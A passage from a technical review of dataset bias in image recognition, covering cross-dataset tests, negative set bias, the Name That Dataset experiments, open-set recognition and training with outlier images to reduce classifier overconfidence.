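An SVM is trained to put each example on the correct side of the decision boundary with a margin, here a score of at least 1 for positives and at most −1 for negatives. The slack ξᵢⱼ is the amount by which the shared weights miss that target, and ρᵢⱼ is the same amount for the dataset's own weights. The shared weights therefore have to classify the examples of every dataset, while the weights for LabelMe only have to classify those of LabelMe. C₁ and C₂ set the importance of the two kinds of error. A very large λ forces the bias vectors towards zero and leaves one classifier for the pooled data, whereas λ = 0 puts no limit on how far each dataset's weights can differ from the shared ones.

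Khosla and colleagues used five classes (bird, car, chair, dog and person) from PASCAL, LabelMe, Caltech-101 and SUN09. They trained on three of the datasets and applied the shared weights to the fourth. Mean AP was 2.8 points higher for classification and 0.7 points higher for detection than with an ordinary SVM trained on the same three datasets pooled. Both methods had the same negatives, so the gain came from keeping track of which dataset each example belonged to.

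The bias vectors captured real differences between datasets. In a mixture of car images from all four, where chance gives an AP of 0.25, PASCAL's vector detected the PASCAL cars with an AP of 0.57. SUN09's vector put a lot of weight on the sky, since many of its cars are on open highways. But even with training images from all four datasets, the shared weights had a mean AP of only 0.709 for cars. The pooled SVM had 0.699, and separate SVMs that each trained and tested on one dataset had 0.743.

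*A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* ran the method's original code on cars, cows, dogs and chairs, again leaving one dataset out. The method usually beat simple pooling with hand-designed features, but pooling usually won with features from a network trained on ImageNet. The paper suggests that the network's features describe images in such detail that they also make the datasets easier to tell apart, leaving less in common for the shared weights to capture.

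A simpler method, self-labelling, did consistently raise accuracy with those features. A classifier trained on Bing search results labelled images from the target dataset, added the two images it classified with the highest confidence in each class to its training set, and repeated this ten times. However, the method requires unlabelled images from wherever the classifier will be used.

### Name That Dataset

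Torralba and Efros also showed that datasets differ by training a classifier to identify which dataset an image came from, a task they called Name That Dataset. If all datasets were fair samples of the same world, the classifier could do no better than chance. They trained a linear SVM on 1,000 images from each of twelve datasets, and it was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. Its accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

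A program shown only crops of cars from five datasets identified the right dataset 61% of the time, against 20% by chance. Caltech-101 mostly had side views of cars, ImageNet had many racing cars, and LabelMe's cars often had small objects in front of them. The datasets therefore differ in their positive examples as well as their negative ones.

Thirteen years later, Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, played the game with much larger collections. YFCC consists of 100 million photographs from Flickr, CC of 12 million captioned images from the internet, and DataComp of a billion captioned images from a general crawl of the web. A neural network trained on a million images from each identified the right collection for 84.7% of new images, against 33.3% by chance. Twenty machine learning researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged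 45.4%. Memorising images doesn't explain the network's accuracy, because when it was trained on three fake "datasets" drawn at random from YFCC, it did no better than chance on new images.

Liu and He also found that a gap between datasets remained. They trained networks to recognise two altered versions of the same image among many other images, a task that needs no labels, because these collections have no common set of them. On each of six collections, the network trained on that collection had the lowest error. A network trained on a mixture of all six, with the same total number of images, had the lowest average error.

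#### Content or image size

It is unclear which features the network uses. Liu and He suspected traces of file compression or colour processing, so they added noise, blurred the images or altered the colours in both the training and test sets. Accuracy stayed between 75% and 81%, which they took as evidence that the network uses more than such traces.

Zeng, Yin and Liu (*Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, 2024) tested the role of content more directly by replacing each image with a version that kept only some of its information. Models named the collection correctly 82.0% of the time from the original images, 69.8% from a map of which pixels were sky, wall, building and so on, and about 52% from a bare list of the objects present. A language model that read only a computer-written caption of each image was correct 64–66% of the time. The collections differ in subject matter.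 YFCC has many outdoor scenes and groups of people, DataComp has many products on plain backgrounds, and CC is in between.

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that image size explains much of the result. Typical image sizes differ between the collections. Programs resize every image to the same dimensions before passing it to the network, which leaves faint traces that depend on the original size. Saleknia and Sabokrou were struck that a tiny network with 7,000 parameters reached 72.4% in Liu and He's tests, far above the human score, which would be surprising if the task required understanding the scene.

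They tested the idea in several ways:

- They gave their trained networks 1,000 computer-generated textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp. The networks assigned 75–83% of them to DataComp. At 640 by 640 pixels, a common size in CC, about half went to CC.
- They shrank all the images to 112 by 112 pixels before enlarging them to the usual 224 by 224, to blur the traces. Accuracy fell from about 85% to about 70%.
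- They shrank each image, enlarged it again and kept only the difference from the original. Networks trained on these differences were right 88–89% of the time.

To measure content alone, Saleknia and Sabokrou used DINOv2, a network trained without labels to describe images. They used a program to sort the DINOv2 descriptions into three clusters, without using information about which collection each image came from, and then matched the clusters to the collections in the way that gave the most agreement. The clusters agreed with the collections for 47% of images. They call this near chance and conclude that the collections differ in content far less than the 84.7% suggests.

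The size traces are clearly real, but these experiments don't show that content matters little. The difference images still contain outlines, and Zeng and colleagues got 71% from outlines alone. Shrinking an image to 112 pixels removes real detail as well as traces, and 70% is still twice chance.

A more basic limit of clustering is that it groups images by whatever varies most, which may not be what distinguishes the collections. Suppose two collections are the same size, and people appear in 60% of the images in the first and 30% in the second. A classifier that assigned images with people to the first collection and all others to the second would be right 65% of the time. But a clustering program might separate indoor images from outdoor ones, and if both collections have the same share of indoor images, its score will be 50%. A low score therefore shows that the collections are not the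 main groups in the data, but not that their content is alike.

The figure also depends on the procedure. It was 40% instead of 47% without a step that compresses the descriptions before clustering. A simple classifier trained on the same DINOv2 descriptions, with the collections as labels, reached 67%. Some of that may also be due to size, because a classifier of this kind could tell DataComp images from sharpened copies 77% of the time. Saleknia and Sabokrou acknowledge that their method can only find differences that DINOv2 represents, and that fields such as medical imaging may lack a comparable network.

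Zeng and colleagues got 64–66% accuracy from captions, which can hardly carry traces of resizing. That result is the best evidence that content differs by more than the clusters suggest. It is still unclear how much of the original 84.7% is due to each cause.

The balance may be different in medicine. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) trained a network to tell apart four collections of chest X-rays after converting them to the same format and size and cropping them to the lungs. It scored 99%. With only the outlines of the organs it scored 89%, so brightness and texture seem to reveal more about the source than anatomy does. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) found that the descriptions general-purpose image networks produce reflect compression and even the camera model. Researchers still use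 the game to check medical datasets, for example in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026).

A high score in Name That Dataset doesn't mean that a car classifier will fail. The classifier can use traces of resizing as a shortcut only if their frequency differs between the dataset's positives and negatives.

### Why the drop can't be blamed on the negatives alone

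The car classifier trained on MSRC had an AP of 68.4 when tested on MSRC and 9.3 when tested on SUN09. SUN09's negatives may include many street scenes unlike anything in MSRC's negative set. Its cars may also be smaller or partly hidden, and the two datasets may use different criteria for labeling car images. The negatives, the cars and the labeling all change at once when a classifier moves between datasets, and AP measures only their combined effect.

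Different causes can produce the same drop in accuracy. The hypothetical boat classifier, trained on few negatives that contained water, ranked an empty lake above a boat on a trailer. Its AP would fall on a new dataset with more empty lakes among the negatives, but also on one with the same negatives and more boats on trailers among the positives.

The same label can mean different things in different datasets. Tommasi, Tuytelaars and Caputo (2014), in *A Testbed for Cross-Dataset Analysis*, matched the classes of twelve datasets by hand. A "bat" was usually the animal, but in SUN it was for baseball or badminton. A "saddle" was for a horse in Caltech-256 and part of a bicycle in SUN, and two of SUN's "skateboards" were snowboards. They counted a SUN image as an example of a class if the object appeared anywhere in the scene's list of objects, a much looser standard than requiring a picture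 of one centred object.

Some experiments remove one of these differences, and a gap remains. Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, trained detectors on two datasets of everyday photographs and two of driving scenes, and found large losses when a detector trained on one type was tested on the other. The losses remained when they scored only the classes that both datasets shared. Converting each predicted label to the closest name in the test dataset's vocabulary raised AP by only 1 to 4 points. So mismatched names explain a small part of the loss, although this check can't correct for annotators who apply the same name differently.

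*A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* includes a test in which all the datasets shared the same 40 classes, so the negative examples showed the same kinds of object in each. The accuracy of the classifier trained on Caltech-256 with neural-network features still fell from 73% on Caltech-256 to 20% on SUN. Different lists of negative classes can't explain that drop, though the images of those classes also differed between the datasets.

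These results show that a large drop can have causes other than the choice of negative classes, but they don't measure how much the negatives contribute. Measuring that requires keeping the positives and their labels fixed and replacing only the negatives.

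## Tests that swap only the negatives

Torralba and Efros ran a test of this kind on car and person detectors. For each of their six datasets, they trained a detector on that dataset's positives and negatives, then tested it in two ways. Both tests used 10 positives from the same dataset and 20,000 negatives, over several runs. The negatives came from that dataset in the first test and from a pool of all six datasets' negatives, which approximated the rest of the world, in the second. Because the number of negatives stayed the same, random guessing would give the same average precision (AP) in both tests.

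| | SUN09 | LabelMe | PASCAL | ImageNet | Caltech-101 | MSRC | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, own negatives | 67.6 | 62.4 | 56.3 | 60.5 | 97.7 | 74.5 | 70.0 |
| Cars, pooled negatives | 53.8 | 51.3 | 47.1 | 65.2 | 97.7 | 70.0 | 64.1 |
| People, own negatives | 67.4 | 68.6 | 53.8 | 60.4 | 100 | 76.7 | 71.1 |
| People, pooled negatives | 52.2 | 58.0 | 42.6 | 63.4 | 100 | 71.5 | 64.6 |

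On SUN09, LabelMe and PASCAL, AP fell by 15% to 22%. Torralba and Efros suggest that the detectors confused some of the other datasets' negatives with cars or people. AP rose slightly on ImageNet, which they attribute to the variety of its negatives. They think Caltech-101 and MSRC were too easy for the swap to matter.

The cross-dataset test also scored detectors trained with their own dataset's negatives, so comparing its scores with the ones here gives a rough idea of the noise. PASCAL's car detector scored 56.3 in this test and 62.1 in the cross-dataset test, and LabelMe's scored 62.4 and 67.6. The other pairs differ by less than 3 points. The drops of 9 to 15 points on SUN09, LabelMe and PASCAL are larger than any of these differences, but ImageNet's gains of 3 and 5 points and MSRC's losses of about 5 could be chance.

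### What the pooled negatives measure

A drop in this test shows that the pool was harder for a detector than its own dataset's negatives, but it doesn't show that those negatives were unrepresentative. Suppose two datasets have identical cars, ten in each test, and the same detector is run on both. None of the first dataset's negatives scores above the cars, but ten of the second dataset's negatives do. By the PASCAL formula, AP is 1 on the first dataset and 0.5 on the second. A pool with half its negatives from each dataset has five of the high-scoring ones, so AP becomes 0.67 on both. The first dataset now seems to have a biased negative set and the second a good one, even though the same detector was used on both and may not have been trained on either.

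The mean AP in this example also falls, from 0.75 to 0.67, because the first few high-scoring negatives lower AP more than later ones do. The mean drops of 8% for cars and 9% for people are therefore weak evidence that detectors handle familiar negatives better than unfamiliar ones. ImageNet's rise could be because its detector learned from varied negatives, but it would also occur if ImageNet's test negatives were unusually hard.

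With only ten positives, a few windows can change the result substantially. If three unlabelled cars were among the 20,000 negatives and scored above the ten labelled ones, AP would fall from 1 to 0.77. A good detector should give unlabelled cars high scores, and some probably came from LabelMe, whose labels are incomplete. Torralba and Efros don't describe any check of the pool. Unlabelled cars would exaggerate the drop only if the pool had more of them than the dataset's own negatives, which is plausible for a carefully labelled dataset but not for LabelMe itself.

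Even careful checks miss some objects that belong to a dataset's classes. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) re-examined 474 ImageNet pictures that earlier annotators had marked as containing none of its 1,000 classes, and found that 197 did contain one.

A score that doesn't drop is also hard to interpret. The Caltech-101 person detector scored 100 with either set of negatives, so no negative in the pool scored above Caltech-101's own people. But it averaged only 23 on the other datasets' people and negatives. Its perfect score with pooled negatives mostly reflects how easy Caltech-101's people were to recognise, so we can't tell from it how the detector would rank the same negatives against harder positives.

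The pool also represents the rest of the world poorly. If none of the six datasets has many pictures of toy cars, a detector can mistake toy cars for real ones with little effect on its score. If each dataset supplied an equal share of the pool, a sixth of it came from the dataset the detector was trained on, which would have reduced the effect of the swap.

The drop from swapping negatives can't be treated as a share of the full cross-dataset drop, because the effects of the positives and the negatives can cancel out. Pooled negatives lowered the PASCAL car detector's score by 9.2 points, but moving to other datasets altogether lowered it by only 2.7, presumably because many of their cars were easier to find. Across all the car detectors, the average drop was 5.9 points with pooled negatives and 27.6 on other datasets, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the negatives account for about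 a fifth of the loss.

### Moving the cows and keeping the negatives

*A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* describes the reverse experiment with whole-image cow classifiers. Each classifier learned from 30 cow images and 1,000 negatives from PASCAL, SUN, ETH80 (the toy objects) or MSRCORID. Each test used 1,000 negatives and 18 cow images, the most SUN could supply. The researchers repeated the experiment with ten random selections of images.

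Unlike the ordinary cross-dataset test, the fixed-negative test took only the cows from another dataset. The negatives came from the dataset the classifier was trained on. The table shows AP scores with DeCAF7 features, the outputs of a late layer in a network trained on ImageNet. The last two columns are averages over the other three datasets.

| Trained on | Own cows, own negatives | Other cows, other negatives | Other cows, own negatives |
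|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL | 46.6 | 40.9 | 38.1 |
| SUN | 40.1 | 16.2 | 27.3 |
| ETH80 | 90.1 | 6.7 | 10.4 |
| MSRCORID | 97.7 | 21.3 | 57.3 |

Keeping the negatives fixed cut the percent drop from 78% to 41% for MSRCORID and from 60% to 32% for SUN. On PASCAL's cows, the MSRCORID classifier scored 14.1 with PASCAL's negatives and 69.4 with MSRCORID's. It could evidently recognise many of PASCAL's cows, but it ranked many of PASCAL's other images above them.

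For ETH80 the drop barely changed, from 92% to 88%. A classifier trained on toy cows seems to miss real ones whatever the negatives are. For PASCAL the drop grew from 12% to 18%, so PASCAL's own negatives were slightly harder for its classifier than those from the other datasets. Some of PASCAL's negatives may contain unlabelled cows.

Could these results just mean that some datasets have harder negatives than others? The separate scores for SUN and MSRCORID suggest not:

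- The SUN classifier, tested on MSRCORID's cows, scored 43.3 against SUN's negatives and 23.6 against MSRCORID's.
- The MSRCORID classifier, tested on SUN's cows, scored 55.1 against MSRCORID's negatives and 39.4 against SUN's.

Each classifier did worse against the other dataset's negatives than its own, which couldn't happen if one set were simply harder for both classifiers. But for PASCAL and SUN, both classifiers did worse against PASCAL's negatives, so general difficulty or wrong labels may be the main cause there.

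The reversal could also have occurred because the cows and the negatives in the ordinary test come from the same dataset. They may share pastures, cameras and image quality, which makes them harder to tell apart, and the fixed-negative test removes that resemblance. The 2011 test's pool also removed much of the resemblance between positives and negatives. If resemblance were all that mattered, AP should have risen with pooled negatives, but it fell clearly on three datasets. Together, the two experiments are stronger evidence that unfamiliar negatives hurt performance than either is alone.

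The size of the effect in a given dataset depends on the features. With the older hand-designed features, *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* reports almost the opposite pattern for two of the datasets. Fixing the negatives cut the drop for ETH80 from 93% to 33%, while the drop for MSRCORID grew from 82% to 87%. Only SUN's drop shrank substantially with all three types of feature. The paper concludes that negative set bias persists whatever the features, which seems right for the four datasets as a group, but results from one type of feature are not enough to judge whether a single dataset's negatives are good or bad.

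### Sadness and amusement parks

In *Contemplating Visual Emotions* (2018), Panda, Zhang and colleagues applied the 2011 test to a deep network that recognises the emotion an image expresses. The paper begins with a photograph of a New Orleans amusement park that had been closed since Hurricane Katrina. Nine out of ten students in their lab recognised it as sad. A network trained on Deep Emotion, the largest dataset of its kind at the time, labelled it "amusement" with 99.9% confidence. Deep Emotion's amusement category was full of amusement parks, and the dataset had no pictures of sad ones.

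For each emotion, Panda and colleagues trained a classifier on 500 positives and 2,000 negatives from one dataset. They then tested it on 200 positives from that dataset and 4,000 negatives, taken either from the same dataset or only from the others. This swap is more complete than the one in 2011, when the pool of negatives included the detector's own dataset.

The researchers tested Deep Emotion and two datasets of their own, Emotion-6 and WEBEmo. Emotion-6 has 8,350 images from Google and Flickr, labelled by people. WEBEmo has about 268,000 stock photographs, labelled automatically by the search terms that found them. In each cell of the table, the first number is the score with the dataset's own negatives, and the second is the score with negatives from the other datasets.

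| Emotion | Deep Emotion | Emotion-6 | WEBEmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 90.6 → 79.0 | 92.4 → 83.6 | 83.9 → 83.4 |
| Fear | 86.0 → 80.8 | 81.1 → 76.0 | 83.0 → 84.8 |
| Sadness | 81.9 → 61.4 | 89.2 → 82.1 | 89.9 → 90.6 |

Panda and colleagues don't say what these scores measure, though most of their other results are accuracies. If these are also accuracies, the sadness classifier trained on Deep Emotion wrongly labeled about 860 more of the 4,000 negatives as sad after the swap, since the positives stayed the same. A program that always answered "not sad" would have had an accuracy of 95%.

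The WEBEmo paper attributes the dataset's stable scores to the variety of its negatives. All the classifiers had the same number of training images, so WEBEmo's size can't explain the result directly. But the scores could also be stable because WEBEmo's own negatives are harder to classify than the ones swapped in. Its automatic labels probably let some sad pictures in among the "not sad" ones, which would lower the score with its own negatives and hide a drop when others replace them.

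Panda and colleagues also conclude that unrepresentative negatives made the classifiers overconfident. However, the amusement park example is only one picture, and the swap test didn't measure overconfidence.

### Finding objects on only one side of the label

Panda and colleagues also looked for the missing images directly. They ran existing object and scene classifiers over the emotion datasets and took the 200 most common categories for each emotion. For each category c, such as balloons, let p be the share of its images that express the emotion, for instance sadness. The conditional entropy is

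H(Y | X = c) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where Y is the label, sad or not sad. It is 1 if half the balloon pictures are sad, 0.47 if one in ten is, and 0 if all or none are. When it is 0, the ideal classifier for that training set would treat a balloon as proof of the label.

In Deep Emotion, about 30% of the object categories had zero entropy for sadness. Balloons, candy stores and parachutes appeared only in pictures that weren't sad. For anger, about 55% of Deep Emotion's scene categories had zero entropy, compared with about 20% of Emotion-6's. In WEBEmo, fewer than 10% of object categories had an entropy below 0.6 for sadness, although some had zero.

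Unlike the swap test, this check needs only one dataset, and it shows which images to collect. Panda and colleagues suggest adding web images of the zero-entropy categories until each category is balanced between the two sides.

But zero entropy can also occur by chance. If a quarter of the images in a dataset are sad, an object that has nothing to do with sadness and appears in three images has a 44% chance of appearing only in sad images or only in the others. WEBEmo is about twelve times the size of Deep Emotion. If the check covered all of each dataset, WEBEmo would have more images of each object and so fewer zeros by chance, even if its images were chosen no better.

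Entropy also depends on how common the emotion is. If one image in ten is sad, an object unrelated to sadness has an entropy of about 0.47. In a dataset where half the images are sad, an object with that entropy would be a clue. Comparing the object's frequency among the positives with its frequency among the negatives would avoid this problem.

### Changing the training negatives

All three swap experiments changed the test negatives, but negative set bias comes from the training negatives. The cleanest way to measure it would be to train two classifiers on the same positives with different negatives, then test both on the same images. Since the test would be equally hard for both, any difference in their scores would come from the training negatives. Torralba and Efros recommend adding negatives from other datasets as a remedy, but they don't report whether it helped.

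Kamalzare et al. and Lee et al. came closer to this design when they added object-free scenes to their training sets. But they chose those scenes to stop their models from relying on a known shortcut, so their gains don't show how much accuracy a classifier loses because of the negatives in a typical dataset.

With artificial data, researchers can change the negatives gradually. *Multiple Instance Learning* (2016) does this to test algorithms that learn from labelled groups of examples, where a group is positive if it contains at least one positive example. The experiment used some letters as negatives in training, and test negatives that differed from them by increasing amounts. Most of the algorithms got worse as the difference grew. This supports the idea that unfamiliar negatives make classifiers perform worse, although separating letters is much simpler than recognising objects in photographs.

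### Tests on newer models

No published study seems to have repeated the 2011 swap on current image classifiers or detectors. Liu and He repeated Name That Dataset instead, and Saleknia and Sabokrou cite researchers who have applied it to licence plates and brain scans.

Some newer tests keep the positives fixed and change the negatives. *PinPoint* (2026) describes an image search benchmark that scores each method with and without hard negatives in the collection and reports the difference in mean AP.

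Rozumnyi and colleagues provide the widest comparison, for programs that have to reject images containing none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They used the same 48,365 ImageNet images as positives in each test and set the threshold so that a program accepted 95% of them. A network called EVA02-L wrongly accepted 1.2% of a set of plant photographs, 16.9% of NINCO (a set checked by hand for ImageNet classes), and 65.0% of the researchers' own set of 655 images. Those 655 images came from ImageNet itself, where they were mislabelled. One showed a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled as an electric ray.

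For each set, Rozumnyi and colleagues report the best of 21 scoring methods, so a badly chosen method doesn't explain the range. On their own set, the best results for eight networks ranged only from 64.4% to 80.2%, so the choice of negatives affected the result far more than the choice of network. Some of the older sets contain ImageNet classes, which inflates their error rates, but NINCO and the new set were both checked for this.

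For detectors, the nearest equivalent is a test by Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *From COCO to COCO-FP*. They kept COCO's 5,000 validation images and added 3,772 ImageNet photographs that contain none of COCO's 80 kinds of object. All 26 detectors with a fixed list of classes lost between 2.8 and 7.8 points of AP. YOLOv9-E fell from 72.8 to 65.7. Adding the new images also moved YOLOv5-X ahead of YOLOX-X and RTMDet-X, which had both scored higher on COCO alone.

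This test added negatives instead of swapping them. The larger number probably matters little, judging by Gupta and colleagues' test, which varied only the number of negatives. The way Liu and colleagues chose the images matters more. They kept only photographs in which another detector, Co-DETR, had found a COCO object with a score above 0.3, then removed by hand any that did contain a COCO object. The losses show that other detectors make many of the same mistakes as Co-DETR, but not how often they would make them on ordinary photographs.

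Most of the drop in AP came from false detections with high scores. YOLOv9-E's AP, averaged over stricter standards for box position, was 55.6 on COCO alone and 50.2 with the added images. It rose to 54.5 when Liu and colleagues ignored every box on the added images that scored above 0.3.

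## High confidence on images unlike any training negative

The formula for the ideal classifier gives a probability only for images that resemble something in the training set. For an image unlike any positive or negative, p₊(x) and p₋(x) are both zero, so the odds are zero divided by zero. A real classifier still outputs a number, which then depends on its design and training method. It can be close to 1 because the training negatives were too easy, or because the image lies far outside the training data and the classifier extrapolates.

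### Easy negatives

Suppose a classifier uses a single feature x. All the positives have x = 1, all the negatives have x = −1, and there are as many of each. Logistic regression, a standard method, gives the probability

P(positive | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w(x − b)))

where b is the position of the decision boundary and the slope w sets how steeply the probability rises there. By symmetry, b is 0. The usual penalty for a training example is −log of the probability of its correct label, which here is log(1 + e^(−w)). A larger w always makes this smaller, so training keeps raising the slope for as long as it runs.

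The positives, at x = 1, score 0.73 with a slope of 1 and 0.99995 with a slope of 10. The higher score is right for them, but a steeper slope also raises the scores between 0 and 1, where there are no training images. If the negatives are all sofas, a van might have x = 0.5. It would score 0.62 with a slope of 1 and 0.99 with a slope of 10, and the training set contains no evidence for either score.

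Adding one negative at 0.3 changes the result. The positives and negatives still don't overlap, so long training moves the boundary towards the midpoint between the closest positive and negative, which is 0.65 here. With a slope of 10, the van at 0.5 now scores 0.18, but a non-target at 0.8 still scores 0.82, or 0.95 if the slope grows to 20. The new negative moves the boundary but doesn't otherwise lower the classifier's confidence in images on the positive side.

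Weight decay limits the slope by adding a penalty for large weights. With a penalty of 0.005w² in the original example, the best slope is about 3.4, the van scores 0.84 and the real positives score 0.97. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) notes that weight decay alone reduces overconfidence, but it doesn't remove it. One of the paper's networks was trained with weight decay to sort the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. Its confidence, the highest of its ten probabilities, averaged 95% on new photographs of those classes and still 80% on pictures of house numbers.

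### Far from the training data

Hein and colleagues also proved that some networks become arbitrarily confident far from their training data. Their theorem covers networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Such a network computes a score for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For almost any input, the network's confidence in one of the classes approaches 1 as every pixel value is multiplied by a larger and larger number.

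The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of convex regions. Within each region the scores are linear, so f_k(x) = v_k · x + a_k for some fixed v_k and a_k. The inputs αx lie on a straight ray, and a straight line can't leave a convex region and re-enter it. Beyond some value of α, the ray therefore stays in one region for good. There the score of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, and the class with the largest v_k · x, which we can call m, pulls ahead of all the others. The confidence in m is

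1 / (1 + Σ e^(α(v_k − v_m) · x + a_k − a_m))

where the sum runs over the other classes. Each (v_k − v_m) · x is negative, so every term in the sum shrinks to zero. For instance, if there are two classes and the leader gains 0.1 for each unit of α, its confidence is 0.52 at α = 1, 0.73 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 100 (ignoring the constants a_k).

The theorem requires that no two classes share the same v_k within a region, since they would then stay tied. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network that breaks this condition. "Almost any" excludes the rare inputs for which two classes tie exactly. A more serious limit is that α must be free to grow, but pixel values have a maximum. To test whether that maximum protects real images, Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until their networks were 99.9% confident, then cut the pixel values back to the valid range.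 Four networks, trained on handwritten digits, house numbers and two sets of small photographs, were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the resulting images.

No choice of negatives can prevent this behaviour, because the theorem holds for any training set. But the theorem doesn't specify which class gets the high confidence. If a network has a "not a car" output, high confidence in it would be correct for most strange images. Some other designs, such as radial basis function networks, avoid the problem. In these networks, each score is a sum of bumps centred on the training images. Far from all the training images, every score is close to 0, so each of K classes gets a probability of about 1/K.

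### Open-set recognition

*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) described a similar problem for the SVMs of the time. Most tests of recognition methods assumed a closed world, in which every class in the test also appears in training. In open-set recognition, the test includes new classes that the classifier has to reject. A linear SVM that separates dogs from frogs and birds accepts everything on the dogs' side of a plane, so it may well accept a raccoon. Scheirer and colleagues cite Torralba and Efros on negative set bias, and add that even detectors trained with millions of negatives have it, because those negatives still come only from known classes.

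They proposed to measure the danger as open space risk, the share of the accepted region's volume that lies far from any training example. Half of an infinite space has infinite volume, so they count only the part inside a large ball. If the training data fit in a ball of radius r and the large ball has radius R, the risk in d dimensions is about

1 − (r / R)^d

When R is twice r, this risk is 0.75 in two dimensions and 0.999 in ten, and one of their sets of image features had 3,780 dimensions. A risk near 1 doesn't mean that nearly all accepted images are wrong, since real photographs may rarely fall in most of that volume. But it is a reason to stop a classifier from accepting images in regions where it has no data.

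Their own classifier, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second plane on the far side of the positives and accepts only what lies between the two. They trained on Caltech-256 and took the test negatives from ImageNet. The new classifier had a significantly higher F-measure, which combines precision and recall, than other linear SVMs in all but one comparison. But the space between two parallel planes is still unbounded in every other direction. The second plane also doesn't exclude a van that lies between the sofas and the cars, so the first plane would have to move closer to the cars to exclude it.

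Scheirer and colleagues also defined the openness of a recognition problem:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

An experiment with 88 classes used each class in turn as the target. Openness, which rises as fewer of the classes are used in training, was 1 − √(60 / 176) = 0.42 with 30 training classes and 0.82 with three. The F-measures of the SVMs and of the 1-vs-set machine fell as openness rose. The formula counts classes but does not account for how similar they are, so leaving out ten kinds of van makes a car classifier's task as "open" as leaving out ten kinds of fruit.

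### Training on "none of these"

A more direct remedy is to collect extra images that contain none of the known classes and train on them. Object detectors have long had a background class, an additional output for regions without any of the target objects. In *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (2018), Dhamija, Günther and Boult argued that a background class works on PASCAL and COCO because of how those datasets are built, but is a likely source of negative set bias in real use.

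Their alternative has no additional output. For an image of a known class, the network gets the usual penalty. For an extra image x, the penalty is

J(x) = −(1/C) Σ log S_c(x)

where C is the number of known classes, S_c(x) is the probability of class c, and the sum runs over all C classes. J is smallest when every class gets the same probability, 1/C. With two classes, an extra image that gets probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 costs 2.31, while an even split costs 0.69. In use, the classifier rejects any image whose highest probability is below a threshold.

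A variant called Objectosphere also controls the length of F(x), the feature vector that feeds the network's last layer. For an extra image, it adds λ‖F(x)‖² to the loss, which pushes the vector's length towards zero. For a known image, it adds λ max(ξ − ‖F(x)‖, 0)², which pushes the length to at least ξ.

The next table shows the share of known images that each method classified correctly when it accepted 1% of the unfamiliar ones. The digit networks used handwritten letters as extra images. The CIFAR-10 networks used half of the class groups in CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs with 100 other classes.

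| Known classes | Unfamiliar test images | No extra images | Background class | Even probabilities | Objectosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Devanagari characters | 8% | 75% | 96% | 97% |
| Digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | 93% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | Other half of CIFAR-100 | 23% | 34% | 35% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 46% | 48% | 43% | 51% |

The benefit extended to Devanagari characters, even though the extra images included none. But the gains were much smaller for photographs, and the even-probability penalty made the network worse at rejecting house numbers.

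Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used the same penalty with far more varied extra images. Outlier exposure minimises

E[−log f_y(x)] + λ E[−(1/k) Σ log f_c(x′)]

where x is a training image with label y, x′ is an extra image, f_c is the probability of class c, k is the number of classes and E denotes an average. The weight λ was 0.5 for images. They started from trained classifiers and continued training for a few more passes through the data. For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers, the extra images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered from the web. Classifiers of larger images had ImageNet-22K, minus the images in the standard set of 1,000 classes.

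One of their three measures was AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a random unfamiliar image as less familiar than a random image of a known class, which is 50% by chance. Average AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10, from 73.1% to 87.9% for CIFAR-100 and from 66.5% to 90.6% for Places365, a dataset of scenes. These averages somewhat overstate how well the method works, because three of the eight test sets for each classifier were computer-generated noise or blobs.

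The same study measured overconfidence directly, on a test set where half the images belonged to known classes and half did not. Any answer for the second half counted as wrong. Training with varied negatives reduced the typical gap between confidence and accuracy from 19.4 to 9.3 percentage points for CIFAR-10, and from 22.3 to 4.8 for house numbers. The size of the gap depends on the even mix of images, but the improvement is good evidence that varied negatives reduce overconfidence, which Torralba and Efros had only conjectured.

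The variety of the extra images mattered more than their number. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with extra images from CIFAR-100 and measured how well it detected unfamiliar images. The area under its precision-recall curve, a measure close to AP, averaged 78.5% with 10 CIFAR-100 classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50. A random 50,000 of the tiny images worked almost as well as the whole collection.

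### Kinds of image missing from the extra set

The table gives AUROC for individual test sets before and after training with extra images, because an average can hide whether the gain extends to images unlike the extra ones. It includes a test by Hein and colleagues, who trained networks to have low confidence on smoothed random noise.

| Known classes | Extra images | Unfamiliar test images | Before | After | Source |
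|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | House numbers | 85.0% | 97.8% | Hein and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | CIFAR-100 | 85.6% | 85.0% | Hein and colleagues |
| House numbers | Tiny images | Icons and emojis | 96.4% | 99.8% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny images | Textures | 73.8% | 84.8% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
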